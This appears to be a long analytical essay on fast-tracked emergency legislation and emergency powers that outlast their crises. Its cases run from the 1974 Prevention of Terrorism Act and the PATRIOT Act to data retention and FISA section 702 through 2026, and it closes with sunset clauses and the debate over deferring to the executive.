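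The committee's witnesses offered less proof that haste makes bad law than they implied. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, called rushed legislation "invariably bad", but its policy officer could name only the dogs law as an example. Baroness Royall, who led the government in the Lords, thought some fast laws were very good. The claim is also hard to test, because nobody can see the law that a slower Parliament would have passed.

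### Birmingham, November 1974

IRA bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs on a Thursday evening. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary, announced new powers the following Monday, and they became law that Friday.

Jenkins had turned down much of this before. When an MP asked on 26 July whether he would seek powers as strong as those in a 1939 law against the IRA, he answered that additional powers would not be helpful at the time, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of debates. The November bill took its exclusion orders, which let a minister ban suspected terrorists from Great Britain, from the 1939 law. Jenkins had also agreed with his predecessors that banning the IRA would not help the police, but on 25 November he told the Commons that his police advisers now accepted a ban as a necessary part of the package. Clive Walker, a law professor, told the Lords committee that the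 Home Office had since admitted drawing up contingency plans in 1973. He did not object to the planning, but he did object to ministers keeping the plans secret until Parliament was least likely to question them.

When Jenkins presented the bill on 27 November, an MP complained that he could not get a copy, though the debate was the next day. Jenkins himself told MPs that the police could hold a suspect for 24 hours on their own authority, and a backbencher pointed out that the bill allowed 48. With a minister's approval, the limit was seven days. Sir Keith Joseph, for the Conservative opposition, spoke of the "inevitably short time" for studying the text and said that "at first sight" the balance between security and liberty looked about right.

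The debate started at 3.52 p.m. and went on through the night. Members voted on whether independent tribunals should hear the cases of people facing exclusion, but the final decision stayed with the home secretary, who could rely on secret evidence. The Lords dealt with the whole bill in one day. Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 28 November 1974* (1974) shows that the same sitting covered European rules on carrying goods by road before members heard that the bill had become law.

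Jenkins defended the bill as a middle course between doing too little about the bombs and damaging the freedoms the bombers were attacking. The powers would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them, and it kept renewing them for years. Sir Joseph Pilling, another retired official, recalled the national mood by asking the committee to imagine Jenkins announcing an inquiry that would report in late 1975, with a law to follow in 1977 or 1978.

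Some speed was reasonable, because an IRA bombing campaign was under way in England and there was a case for letting the police hold a suspect while they compared fingerprints, or check travellers at ports. But the police had used their ordinary powers to arrest six men for the Birmingham bombings within about a day. Those six were innocent, and the courts did not free them until 1991. The case for rushing the rest of the bill was weaker. Jenkins said that he had never claimed a ban on the IRA would by itself reduce attacks, and that he wanted to spare the public the affront of demonstrations in its support. Parliament could have spent a few weeks on the ban, and on exclusion without a judge, while the police used the new detention power. It might also have looked harder at the seven-day limit on detention, which the European Court of Human Rights later ruled against.

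### The USA PATRIOT Act, 2001

On 19 September 2001, eight days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Attorney General John Ashcroft sent Congress a draft bill that he wanted passed within about a week. Congress took five weeks. The House Judiciary Committee cut back some of the draft and approved its own version 36 to 0 on 3 October, an unusual agreement between some of the most conservative and most liberal members of the House. But the Senate Judiciary Committee never voted on a version.

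On 12 October the House leadership replaced the committee's bill with a text close to the one the Senate had passed the night before. The House passed it the same day by 337 to 79, though few members had had any chance to read it. Negotiators then settled the differences in private while anthrax letters closed congressional offices. The House debated the final text, more than 300 pages long, for forty minutes under a procedure that allowed no amendments.

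Russ Feingold of Wisconsin cast the only Senate vote against the USA PATRIOT Act. When he tried to amend an earlier version, Tom Daschle, the majority leader and a fellow Democrat, said he sympathised with many of the ideas but cared more about getting a law passed. Senators set aside three of Feingold's amendments by wide margins. Daschle had not addressed their merits, and did not need to because the vote was due that night.

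Several of the main provisions were older than the attacks:

- Federal investigators could already record the numbers a telephone dialled, on a weaker standard than a wiretap requires. The Clinton administration had proposed in 2000 to extend this power clearly to the internet.
- A House committee had approved new rules against foreign money laundering in 2000, but the bill stalled in the Senate.
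- Since 1986 criminal investigators had been able to get "roving" wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone. The Act gave the same power to intelligence investigators.

Joe Biden, then a senator, said that Ashcroft's bill was essentially the one he had drafted after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Congress had been considering the proposal for years and had time to hold hearings, which weakens the excuse for voting without them. An old proposal can still be a good one, and the attacks were a fair reason to look again at terrorist finance. But some of the bill had little to do with terrorism. The Act let agents investigating any federal crime search a home and tell the owner later, and Congress put no expiry date on that power.

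The best defence of the Act concerns information sharing between intelligence and criminal investigators. Two weeks before the attacks, an FBI agent working on criminal cases asked to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers. Colleagues refused because they thought the rules separating intelligence from criminal work forbade it. The 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan inquiry that reported in 2004, found that everyone involved had been confused about those rules. If nobody knew what agents were allowed to tell each other, and further attacks were possible, Congress had good reason to settle the matter within days. The case for haste was much weaker for the provisions on delayed-notice searches and business records.

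Defenders can add that the administration made concessions. The House insisted that sixteen of the surveillance provisions expire at the end of 2005, which Ashcroft had not wanted. Members who distrusted the bill could reassure themselves that those provisions would come back to Congress.

### The Protect America Act, 2007

A 1978 law requires American agencies to get a special court's approval for much of their foreign-intelligence surveillance inside the United States. By 2007, many calls between foreigners passed through American cables. That January, a judge of the court approved a broad programme of interception, but in the spring a second judge read the law more strictly. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, later told the *El Paso Times* that the agencies had a reprieve until 31 May and far less capability afterwards.

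The gap was real, and both parties in Congress largely agreed that the government shouldn't need a warrant to listen to two foreigners abroad. In April, the administration had asked for a wider rewrite of the 1978 law. Democrats wanted to see the legal opinions behind the secret wiretapping that President Bush ordered after September 11, and the White House would not hand them over. Three months went by, and the public did not learn of the court's ruling until the end of July.

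Several warnings then came within a few weeks. On 10 July Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, told the *Chicago Tribune* he had a "gut feeling" about an attack that summer. On 17 July the intelligence agencies published an estimate that the country was in a heightened threat environment. Bush said in his radio address of 28 July that every day of delay increased the danger. In early August members of Congress heard of a possible plot against the Capitol, and Senator Trent Lott said it would be good to leave town until 12 September. Bush asked Congress to put off its August recess until it had passed a bill.

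Democratic leaders brought a narrower bill to the House on 3 August. To save time they used a procedure that bars amendments and requires a two-thirds majority, so the bill failed despite a majority of 218 to 207. The administration's bill passed the next night, with 41 Democrats in favour. It let the government intercept, without individual warrants, the communications of anyone reasonably believed to be abroad, including their calls with Americans at home. The court could review the government's general procedures only afterwards, and had to accept them unless they were clearly wrong.

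That September, Jane Harman, a California Democrat and formerly her party's senior member on the House intelligence committee, said that the claim about the Capitol was bogus and that the intelligence agencies had known it. If she is right, the urgency was manufactured, but outsiders have not seen the intelligence. No attack followed, but that proves little, since real threats are not always carried out. McConnell weakened his own case the same month by telling senators that the new law had helped to stop a bomb plot in Germany, a statement he then had to withdraw.

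Congress could have passed a short fix for foreign calls in an evening without harming anyone. The warnings did not justify the extra power over calls with Americans, which Congress could have considered in September. Members did set the Act to expire after 180 days, which suggests that many who voted for it shared this doubt.

### Ninety-three days for the government, seven for Parliament

On 8 April 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. British police used such records every day, under regulations based on the directive. On 10 July, 93 days after the ruling, the home secretary, Theresa May, announced emergency legislation. It became law a week later, on 17 July.

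The Parallel Parliament's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill (Business of the House)* (2014), a transcript of the debate on the timetable, records the minister, James Brokenshire, offering MPs "some nine hours" for debate. Caroline Lucas, the Green MP, asked why the government had not brought the bill three months earlier. Brokenshire said that ministers had been seeking clarity about the judgment, and that other legal challenges and pressure from the industry had brought matters to a tipping point. Julian Huppert, a Liberal Democrat from the governing coalition, asked what would happen if Parliament passed the bill in September. Brokenshire replied that companies might stop co-operating and that there might be a legal challenge, but he gave no date for either. Another Liberal Democrat asked whether the House could have put off its summer recess, and got no direct answer.

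MPs approved the timetable by 436 votes to 49, after a deal between the three largest parties. David Davis MP's *David Davis votes against the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill* quotes a Labour member who called it "democratic banditry resonant of a rogue state". The opening debate began at 1.51 p.m., the committee stage at 5.16 and the final debate at 9.15, according to UK Parliament's *MPs debated Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill* (2014). Labour's David Hanson said that ministers could have prepared a bill even before the ruling, but he supported them, citing investigations into child abuse and terrorism. Tom Watson, also Labour, moved that the Act expire in 2014 instead of 2016, which would have forced a proper debate that autumn. He lost by 454 to 56, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill* (2014).

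This is the clearest self-made deadline of the four. Ministers chose when to publish the bill, and their deadline was the start of their own holiday, not a date set by an attack. *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014*, compiled by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, lists an official impact assessment dated 27 June, so the policy was in writing at least thirteen days before Parliament heard of it. The ordinary ten weeks would only just have fitted between April and July, because one parliamentary session ended in May and the next did not open until 4 June. If ministers had published a draft on 4 June, Parliament would have had six weeks.

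It is harder to say whether the urgency was also manufactured. Ministers were largely responsible for the date but blamed the ruling and the companies, which counts against them. But no document shows that they privately thought September would be safe, and there is a more ordinary explanation for the timing, which is that the coalition's two parties had to agree on surveillance and saw it very differently. A Conservative MP asked whether the Liberal Democrats had held the bill up, and Brokenshire answered that the government always gives legislation due consideration.

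### The Lords committee's eight questions

In 2009 the Constitution Committee recommended that a minister who wants to fast-track a bill should first answer eight questions, in a statement to the Lords and in the notes published with the bill. The government replied that ministers were prepared to cover these points, and the committee welcomed this in January 2010. The 2014 bill is a fair test of the eight questions.

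| What the minister must answer | The 2014 bill |
|---|---|
| Why is fast-tracking necessary? | Ministers pointed to the ruling and nervous companies. They did not explain why they had waited until July. |
| What justifies it for each part of the bill? | For clauses 3 to 7, on companies based abroad, very little. The court had not ruled on them. |
| What has the government done to give Parliament as much time as possible? | Almost nothing. It published the draft on 10 July and kept the recess. |
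| How far could outside groups influence the policy? | Hardly at all. Fifteen legal experts sent MPs an open letter. |
| Is there a sunset clause, and if not, why not? | Yes, at the end of 2016. |
| Is there a way to review the law afterwards, and if not, why not? | Yes. May agreed to write a review by the independent reviewer of terrorism laws into the bill. |
| Has anyone assessed whether existing law is enough? | In part. The British regulations were still in force, but open to challenge. |
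| Have the relevant parliamentary committees been able to examine it? | Not in time for MPs. The first Lords report came out on 16 July, after the Commons had finished. |

The committee accepted that Parliament had to legislate urgently on data retention, according to UK Parliament's *Handling of Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill* (2014). But it objected to the months lost before the bill appeared and to the clauses on foreign companies. May said those clauses made clear that existing law already covered such companies. If so, they could have waited until the autumn, though she might fairly have replied that a company in California was unlikely to obey a law that it doubted applied to it.

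Another Lords committee, which checks the powers that bills give to ministers, found that the home secretary could issue retention notices at once but would have no duty to make the regulations meant to limit them. Its report appeared at nine in the morning on 17 July, the day of the last Lords debates. Given two weeks, the committee would probably have pressed the government to make the regulations compulsory.

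Ministers gave their best answers on the sunset clause and the review, which help only after the law is in force, and their worst on the questions about time. They also face few consequences for a poor answer. The Lords committee can advise peers not to suspend the standing order that forbids two stages of a bill in one day, but it has no say over the Commons. The government never accepted the committee's presumption that fast-tracked laws should expire, and promised only to consider each case. Baroness Laing, a more recent member of the committee, has told the Lords that the notes to another fast-tracked bill left some of the questions unanswered.

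### What the courts did with the 2014 Act

Davis, a Conservative, and Watson took the government to court together. On 17 July 2015, exactly a year after the bill became law, the High Court ruled that its data retention provisions breached the rights to privacy and data protection in EU law, because Parliament had not limited the use of the records to serious crime or required a court or independent body to approve access first. The judges delayed the effect of their order until the following March to give Parliament time to legislate properly, and remarked that laws made in haste are more prone to error.

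The government appealed, and the Court of Appeal sent questions to the European court. In December 2016, ten days before the Act was due to expire, the European judges held that EU law forbids states to require general and indiscriminate retention of such data. The Court of Appeal made its own declaration against the Act in January 2018, a year after it expired.

The week in July does not explain all of this. The law that replaced the Act in 2016 spent nine months in Parliament, with committees and witnesses, and in 2018 the High Court found the same two faults in it. By then ministers had been defending their view of the law for years. More time in 2014 would not necessarily have changed that view, but it would have let MPs hear the objections before they voted.

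## What happens to the powers after the deadline has passed

Britain's data-retention Act of 2014 expired on schedule, but a permanent law with much the same powers replaced it. Most of the powers in the earlier cases also lasted far longer than the crises that produced them.

| Power | Original term | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin resolution, 1964 | No end date | Congress repealed it in January 1971 |
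| Prevention of Terrorism Act, UK, 1974 | Six months | Parliament renewed or re-enacted it until 2001, when a permanent law took over |
| Force against those behind the September 11 attacks, 2001 | No end date | Still in force |
| PATRIOT Act section 215, 2001 | To the end of 2005 | Congress let it lapse in March 2020 |
| Force against Iraq, 2002 | No end date | Congress repealed it in December 2025 |
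| Protect America Act, 2007 | 180 days | Section 702 replaced it in 2008 and lapsed in June 2026, though collection goes on |

### Why a temporary power stays

An agency that receives a new power hires people to use it and builds it into its routine. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the American government says that more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief, the president's morning intelligence summary, relies on information collected under section 702. This makes ending the power look reckless, although the figure measures only how much agencies use it, and they might have obtained some of the information another way. Legislators can seldom tell whether they could have, because the agencies hold the records.

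Renewing a power takes less work than granting it did. British ministers renewed the Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974 and its successors by order, which MPs could approve or reject but not amend. An American president continues a national emergency by publishing a notice.

Fear of blame leads legislators to renew such laws as well as to pass them. In August 2019 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, wrote to Congress that the NSA had suspended a telephone-records programme after weighing its value against its costs and compliance problems. In the same letter he asked Congress to make the legal authority for the programme permanent.

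Finally, hurried laws tend to be broad, and officials later find uses for them that few people mentioned in the debate. For example, the PATRIOT Act allowed delayed-notice searches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found from the courts' reports that investigators requested 11,129 warrants or extensions for such searches in 2013. Only 51 of the requests concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs.

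### Wars that outgrew their authorisations

About 20,000 American troops were in South Vietnam when Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, and by April 1969 there were 543,000. Nicholas Katzenbach, the undersecretary of state, told senators in 1967 that the resolution and the Southeast Asian defence treaty together were the "functional equivalent" of a declaration of war. The Senate voted 81 to 10 for repeal in June 1970, and the repeal became law the following January, but the war went on. President Nixon's officials said he did not need the resolution, because a commander in chief may protect troops already in the field. American bombing of Cambodia stopped only in August 1973, when Congress cut off the money.

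In September 2001 Congress authorised force against anyone who had planned or aided that month's attacks or harboured those responsible. The law named no country and set no end date. *The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Savell, 2021), a study for Brown University's Costs of War project, found that presidents had cited the law for operations in 22 countries. In 2014 President Obama applied it to Islamic State, which al-Qaeda had disowned earlier that year. His lawyers argued that the group had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, which American forces had fought for years under the same law. The argument is reasonable, but Congress could not have considered it when it passed the law in 2001.

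Presidents also found new uses for the 2002 Iraq authorisation. In July 2014 the White House told Congress that it no longer relied on the authorisation and would support its repeal, but two months later cited it as a further basis for striking Islamic State. The Trump administration cited it again in January 2020 to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. The Senate voted for repeal in 2023, but the House did not act. Congress repealed it in the annual defence bill that Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Ten weeks later he went to war with Iran without authorisation from Congress. Repeal keeps presidents from citing an old authorisation, but it does little to restrain one who claims that he can act alone.

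### Britain's temporary Act

Parliament re-enacted the 1974 Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and each version kept the words "Temporary Provisions" in its title. The 1984 version extended the arrest powers to suspects in international terrorism, which was unrelated to the Birmingham bombs. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that police had broken the law by holding four men for more than four days without taking them before a judge. The government responded by opting out of the rule, on the ground that there was a public emergency in Northern Ireland, and kept its seven-day limit on detention.

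Regular renewal had some effect. Ministers commissioned outside reviews, and in 1998 the Blair government let the power to exclude people from Great Britain lapse. The Terrorism Act 2000, which took effect in February 2001, improved on the earlier law by requiring a judge to approve longer detentions, and Parliament had months to examine it. But it made most of the remaining powers permanent two years after the Good Friday Agreement, when the violence that had justified them was receding. Parliament later raised the detention limit to 14 days and then to 28, four times as long as in 1974, before returning it to 14.

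### Telephone records under section 215

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let investigators obtain business records that were relevant to a terrorism inquiry. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, accepted that the telephone records of millions of Americans were all relevant, because analysts might need to search them for a suspect's contacts. The NSA then collected the numbers, times and durations of calls in bulk. Congress had made fourteen of the Act's sixteen expiring provisions permanent that March and kept renewing section 215. The public learned of the bulk collection in June 2013, from documents that the contractor Edward Snowden had leaked.

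In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, reported that it had not found "a single instance" of a threat to the United States in which the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The programme had helped to identify one unknown suspect in seven years, and he was not planning an attack. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that the law did not permit the programme. Supporters replied that the records were useful for ruling out domestic links to a foreign plot. The board thought this benefit too small to justify the intrusion.

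Section 215 was due to expire again in June 2015, and opponents used the date to make Congress end bulk collection. A narrower programme, under which telephone companies kept the records, cost about $100 million over four years and twice gave the FBI information it did not already have, according to the board's later report. Coats wanted to keep the authority for this programme. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020 when the House, the Senate and Trump could not agree on a renewal.

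### Section 702 reaches its deadline

The Protect America Act expired in February 2008, and that July Congress replaced it with section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The surveillance court approves general procedures once a year, and the agencies choose the targets, all foreigners abroad. An official estimate put the number of targets at 349,823 in 2025. The agencies also collect what the targets write and say to Americans, and the FBI may search that material for a particular American without a warrant.

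In the opinion newsletter *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, Locke Step cites an April 2022 court opinion that counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. The searches covered people arrested in protests, suspects in the Capitol attack and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The August 2007 debate had been mainly about calls between foreigners.

Congress renewed section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal made more than fifty reforms, according to House Intelligence Committee Democrats. Goitein (2026) told Congress that it also greatly widened the range of companies and organisations that the government can compel to help. The FBI's reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but Goitein warned that the real number might be much higher because the bureau did not track every search. In March 2026 the court objected to search filters that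 let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the law requires, according to a Wired report cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but by late October it had published neither.

The 2024 renewal ran out in April 2026.

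| Date in 2026 | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 17 April | The House blocked renewals of five years and eighteen months, and Congress agreed an extension to 30 April |
| 29 April | The House passed a three-year renewal, 235 to 191, with limited changes |
| 30 April | Congress passed a 45-day extension instead; the House vote was 261 to 111 |
| 5 June | The Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill |
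| 11 June | The House rejected another short extension, 198 to 218 |
| 12 June | Section 702 lapsed |

A bipartisan group in Congress has wanted a warrant requirement for almost two decades, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reported, and some Republicans voted no because the bills lacked one. In June, most Democrats refused to support any extension until Trump reversed his choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence.

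Supporters had warned for years of what a lapse would do. Kim's *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (2026) describes national security officials hurrying in April to prepare for possible blind spots during a fragile ceasefire with Iran. Just before the June lapse, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the matter "truly a life-or-death issue". He accepted that collection might continue under the court's approval of March 2026, but said that nobody had tested this in court, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The surveillance court had considered a very similar question in 2008, after the Protect America Act expired. It held that orders issued to companies before the expiry still bound them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's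 Repeal* (2026). Under the 2008 law, existing orders also run until their own expiry dates, and companies keep their legal protection while they comply.

Collection continued after the lapse. In November Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial fall in the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The agencies therefore did not lose the power on 12 June, and because they still have it, the testimony does not show that they could do without it. The court's approval runs to 17 March 2027, which gave officials nine more months than the June warnings implied. Clayton could still argue for hurrying because companies might start to refuse.

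The next deadline is partly political. The attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to act by 9 December, according to Locke Step, more than three months before collection would have to stop. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. Himes advised Republicans to settle the matter before then, because a Democratic Congress would pass a very different section 702. Some members want to put the renewal in the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes and which it used in December 2023 to extend section 702 for four months. More than 25 civil-society groups objected in a joint letter that members would then get no separate vote on a warrant. In mid-November the negotiators had still not settled the question. An extension of a few months would meet the security argument and leave the decision on a warrant to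 the new Congress.

### Forty-five national emergencies

In 1973 Nixon threatened to use a forgotten Civil War-era law to keep fighting in Cambodia without new money from Congress. The threat led senators to look for every emergency power Congress had given away, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the total at more than 470. Little recounts that the senators also found four outdated emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and introduced yearly expiry for emergencies.

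Presidents have since declared emergencies much faster than they have ended them. Fortune (2019) reported 31 in force in January 2019, the Federation of American Scientists (2021) counted 38 two years later, and The Preamble counted 48 in 2025. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists every declaration and its status. Of the emergencies declared by July 2025, at least 45 were still in force in late June 2026. They were almost 14 years old on average, and twelve were more than 20 years old. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. The list records neither a renewal nor an end for several others, including three that Trump declared in February 2025 to put tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. This may explain the gap between 45 and 48.

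Most of these emergencies provide the legal basis for economic sanctions, and nobody's civil liberties depend on whether the president renews the one on Burundi, which Biden ended in 2021, or the one on Belarus, which Trump continued in May. But the yearly review means little. In 2014 Obama ended the working provisions of a 2003 order protecting Iraqi oil funds, yet the emergency behind it is still in force. Congress has almost never held the six-monthly reviews the Act requires, according to The Preamble.

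Old emergencies matter because officials can find new uses for them. The main sanctions law dates from 1977 and lets a president "regulate" imports. In April 2025 Trump declared persistent trade deficits an emergency and used the law to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. By Goitein's count, he had declared nine emergencies by September of that year, compared with eleven in Biden's four years. Presidents had averaged about seven per four-year term since 1981, according to an analysis of Brennan Center data in The Spokesman-Review. In January 2026 Trump declared two more, over Venezuelan oil revenue and Cuba.

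On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs. The Court did not decide whether trade deficits were an emergency. Trump ended the tariffs under that law the same day, but on 24 March he continued the trade-deficit emergency for another year. Goitein writes that weeks after Trump announced that the "invasion" at the southern border had ended, he used the border emergency to transfer hundreds of miles of federal land there to the Defense Department. *Manufactured Emergencies* quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

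### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, using expert ratings of how democratic each country was in each year. They found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase. If the yearly chance of erosion were, hypothetically, 4 per cent in ordinary times, it would be 7 per cent under an emergency, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm.

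The causation may also run the other way. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts and the press has a reason to declare an emergency, so the declaration may be an early sign of decline. President Yoon's planning in South Korea, more than a year before he declared martial law, fits this explanation. War or economic collapse can also produce both an emergency and a weaker democracy. Researchers can adjust for the causes they can measure, but they cannot measure a leader's intentions. A country's democracy rating may also drop because of an emergency measure itself, such as a ban on gatherings, even if the government later lifts it. India's democracy declined sharply after Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975 and recovered after she called an election in 1977 and lost.

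Covid-19 avoided part of this problem, because the virus reached nearly every country within months, whatever their leaders intended. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Amanda Edgell and colleagues (2021) followed 144 countries through 2020 and recorded where governments broke democratic standards, for instance by setting no time limit on emergency measures or by restricting the press. They found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths, which weakens the claim that the violations were needed to save lives. The study covers less than a year, so it can't show whether the damage lasted.

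Together, these studies are good evidence that states of emergency often coincide with democratic decline, but weaker evidence that they cause it. They are also a poor guide to the United States, where at least one national emergency has been in force every year since 1979, so recording only whether an emergency was in force would show no change over that period.

### Sunset clauses and rising majorities

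A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The idea is at least as old as the Roman Republic, where a dictator held office for six months at most and the consuls decided when one was needed. Sunset clauses helped to end bulk collection of telephone records in 2015 and made Congress take up the warrant question again in 2026. Without an expiry date, opponents would have had to find the time and votes to reopen each law.

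But a sunset clause also sets a new deadline, which a government can use much as it used the first. On 17 April 2026, three days before section 702 was due to expire, House members voted after midnight on a 14-page amendment that their leaders had announced shortly before. Repeated short extensions spread the pressure over several months without giving members much more time to study the text.

Whether emergency powers outlast their deadline depends heavily on who has to act when it arrives. Trump's control of the Washington police in 2025 ended after 30 days because only Congress could extend it, and Congress did not. National emergencies continue because presidents renew them on their own. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan bill, would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A House committee backed the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it.

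Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed a stricter version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature met. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. A two-month extension would need 60 per cent of the vote, the next 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. Ackerman expected most members to support almost any emergency at first and to become slower to end it later. As the threshold rises, the government has to persuade more of its opponents, and eventually just over a fifth of the members can end the emergency by voting against renewal.

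Under Ackerman's rule, Congress would have needed 80 per cent majorities to renew section 215 in May 2011. The House renewed it by 250 to 153, or 62 per cent, and the Senate by 72 to 23, or 76 per cent. The rule would therefore have ended bulk collection two years before the public knew about it and, judging by the oversight board's findings, the country would have lost little. The House's three-year renewal of section 702 in April 2026 won 55 per cent, too little even for the rule's 60 per cent stage.

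Opponents of the proposal can point to June 2026, when House Democrats who supported section 702 voted against extending it because of a dispute over one appointment. A rule that gives a fifth of the members a veto would invite more bargaining of this kind, perhaps during a real attack. Ackerman would reply that the legislature could still pass ordinary laws by a simple majority.

That reply points to the more serious weakness, which is that a government can avoid the rising majorities by using ordinary law from the start. France ended a two-year state of emergency in November 2017 by moving several of its police powers into permanent legislation. South Africa's constitution has a rule like Ackerman's, under which every extension of a state of emergency after the first needs the support of 60 per cent of the National Assembly. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers instead declared a "state of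 disaster" under an ordinary statute and extended it month by month for two years without a vote in the Assembly. Section 702 is ordinary law too. Rising majorities would restrain a government only if they applied to particular powers, such as detention without charge or searches without a warrant, whatever it called the situation.

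## When the hurry is real, and the case for trusting officials

Sometimes a government has to act before anyone can check its reasons. Congress can't debate whether to intercept an airliner, and in an epidemic a week of hearings may lead to thousands of deaths. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule built a general theory on this in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that in an emergency a government should be free to use any legal measure that passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and that judges should defer to it, upholding its position whenever it has some rational basis.

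Theirs is the best-known version of the *deference argument*, which says that legislatures and courts should leave emergency decisions to the executive because it is faster and better informed. In *Online Symposium*, Fisher (2007), a critic then at the Library of Congress, largely accepts their description of what happens in emergencies: "the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer". Fisher disagrees with them about whether Congress and the courts should give way.

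The case for trusting officials has four premises: the executive is faster than the other branches, it knows more, delay leads to deaths, and panic and abuse are rarer than critics say. It also compares the executive with courts and legislatures. In a review for the Brennan Center, Aziz Huq explains that Posner and Vermeule admit that executives make mistakes, but think they make no more in a crisis than at other times, while courts perform worse. A list of executive blunders therefore doesn't refute them. Critics have to show that judges and legislators would do better, or that officials become less reliable under pressure.

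### Speed, and why nurses follow rules

Critics accept that the executive is faster but dispute what follows from that. Holmes (2009), a law professor at New York University, describes in *In Case of Emergency* how two nurses rushed in to give his daughter a transfusion while she lay in a coma. One read the blood type from the bag and the other from her chart, then they swapped and repeated the check. They took the time to do this because people under pressure make fatal mistakes that a simple check would catch. Holmes concludes that emergency staff follow rules because they have no time to think. A team can also rehearse a rule in advance, which it can't do with one person's discretion.

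Defenders of executive power can answer that transfusions are all much alike, whereas the attacks of 11 September 2001 fitted neither criminal law nor the laws of war. Holmes replies that they confuse urgency with novelty. A house fire is urgent but familiar, so firefighters can follow a drill. The danger that terrorists will get a nuclear weapon is new, but it will last for decades, so officials have time to consult and revise their plans. Firefighters can use rules about what to do, while officials facing a lasting danger can use rules about how to decide, just as a hospital requires a second opinion before major surgery. A government can settle in advance who will review each detention, even though it may not know whom it will need to detain.

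Holmes's analogy is weakest where a danger is new and immediate, because responders then have no drill to follow and no time to consult. He accepts that they should drop rules that prevent an effective response, and one of his examples shows that rules can do harm. In Michigan, a five-step checklist cut bloodstream infections in intensive care units by two-thirds within three months. A federal office then stopped the checklist because it thought its use violated the right to informed consent.

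*Some Initial Thoughts on Posner and Vermeule* (Opinio Juris, 2007) grants that if terrorists were about to set off a nuclear weapon in Chicago, the executive should do whatever it took to stop them, legal or not. But the author doesn't see why the continuing threat of terrorism should make Congress defer as well. Speed matters far less when officials have months instead of minutes, yet Posner and Vermeule ask for deference in both cases.

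### Knowledge and its blind spots

Officials usually know more about a threat than judges do, and a judge who overrules a warning she can't evaluate may get people killed. But a rule of deference gives officials little reason to share what they know. In 1943 the Supreme Court deferred to the army and upheld the curfew on Japanese Americans without seeing the report in which General DeWitt denied that time was short.

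David Cole, a law professor who also criticised the torture memoranda, thinks the problem would remain even if officials were honest. In *No Reason to Believe* (2008), he argues that because people rely on the executive for their security, they should doubt that it gives enough weight to liberty. He wants judges, who have a different job, to review how it balances the two. Judges might undervalue security, so this doesn't prove that they would strike a better balance. But it is a good reason for them to review decisions after the event, when the urgency has passed and the government can show them more of its evidence.

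Holmes adds that secrecy and speed help officials carry out a policy but probably do more harm than good while they are choosing one. Someone assessing an unfamiliar threat needs people who will point out mistakes.

### Do frightened legislators give too much?

Vermeule makes his best case on the fourth premise. *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule 2008) examines three laws passed after terrorist attacks and finds that each gave the executive much less than it had asked for, contrary to the critics' usual claim that frightened legislators give it whatever it wants.

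| Law | What the executive wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation of force, US, September 2001 | Force against those behind the attacks, and to pre-empt any future "terrorism or aggression" | Force against those behind the attacks and those who harboured them |
| PATRIOT Act, US, October 2001 | Power to detain foreigners indefinitely without review by a judge | Seven days, with judicial review |
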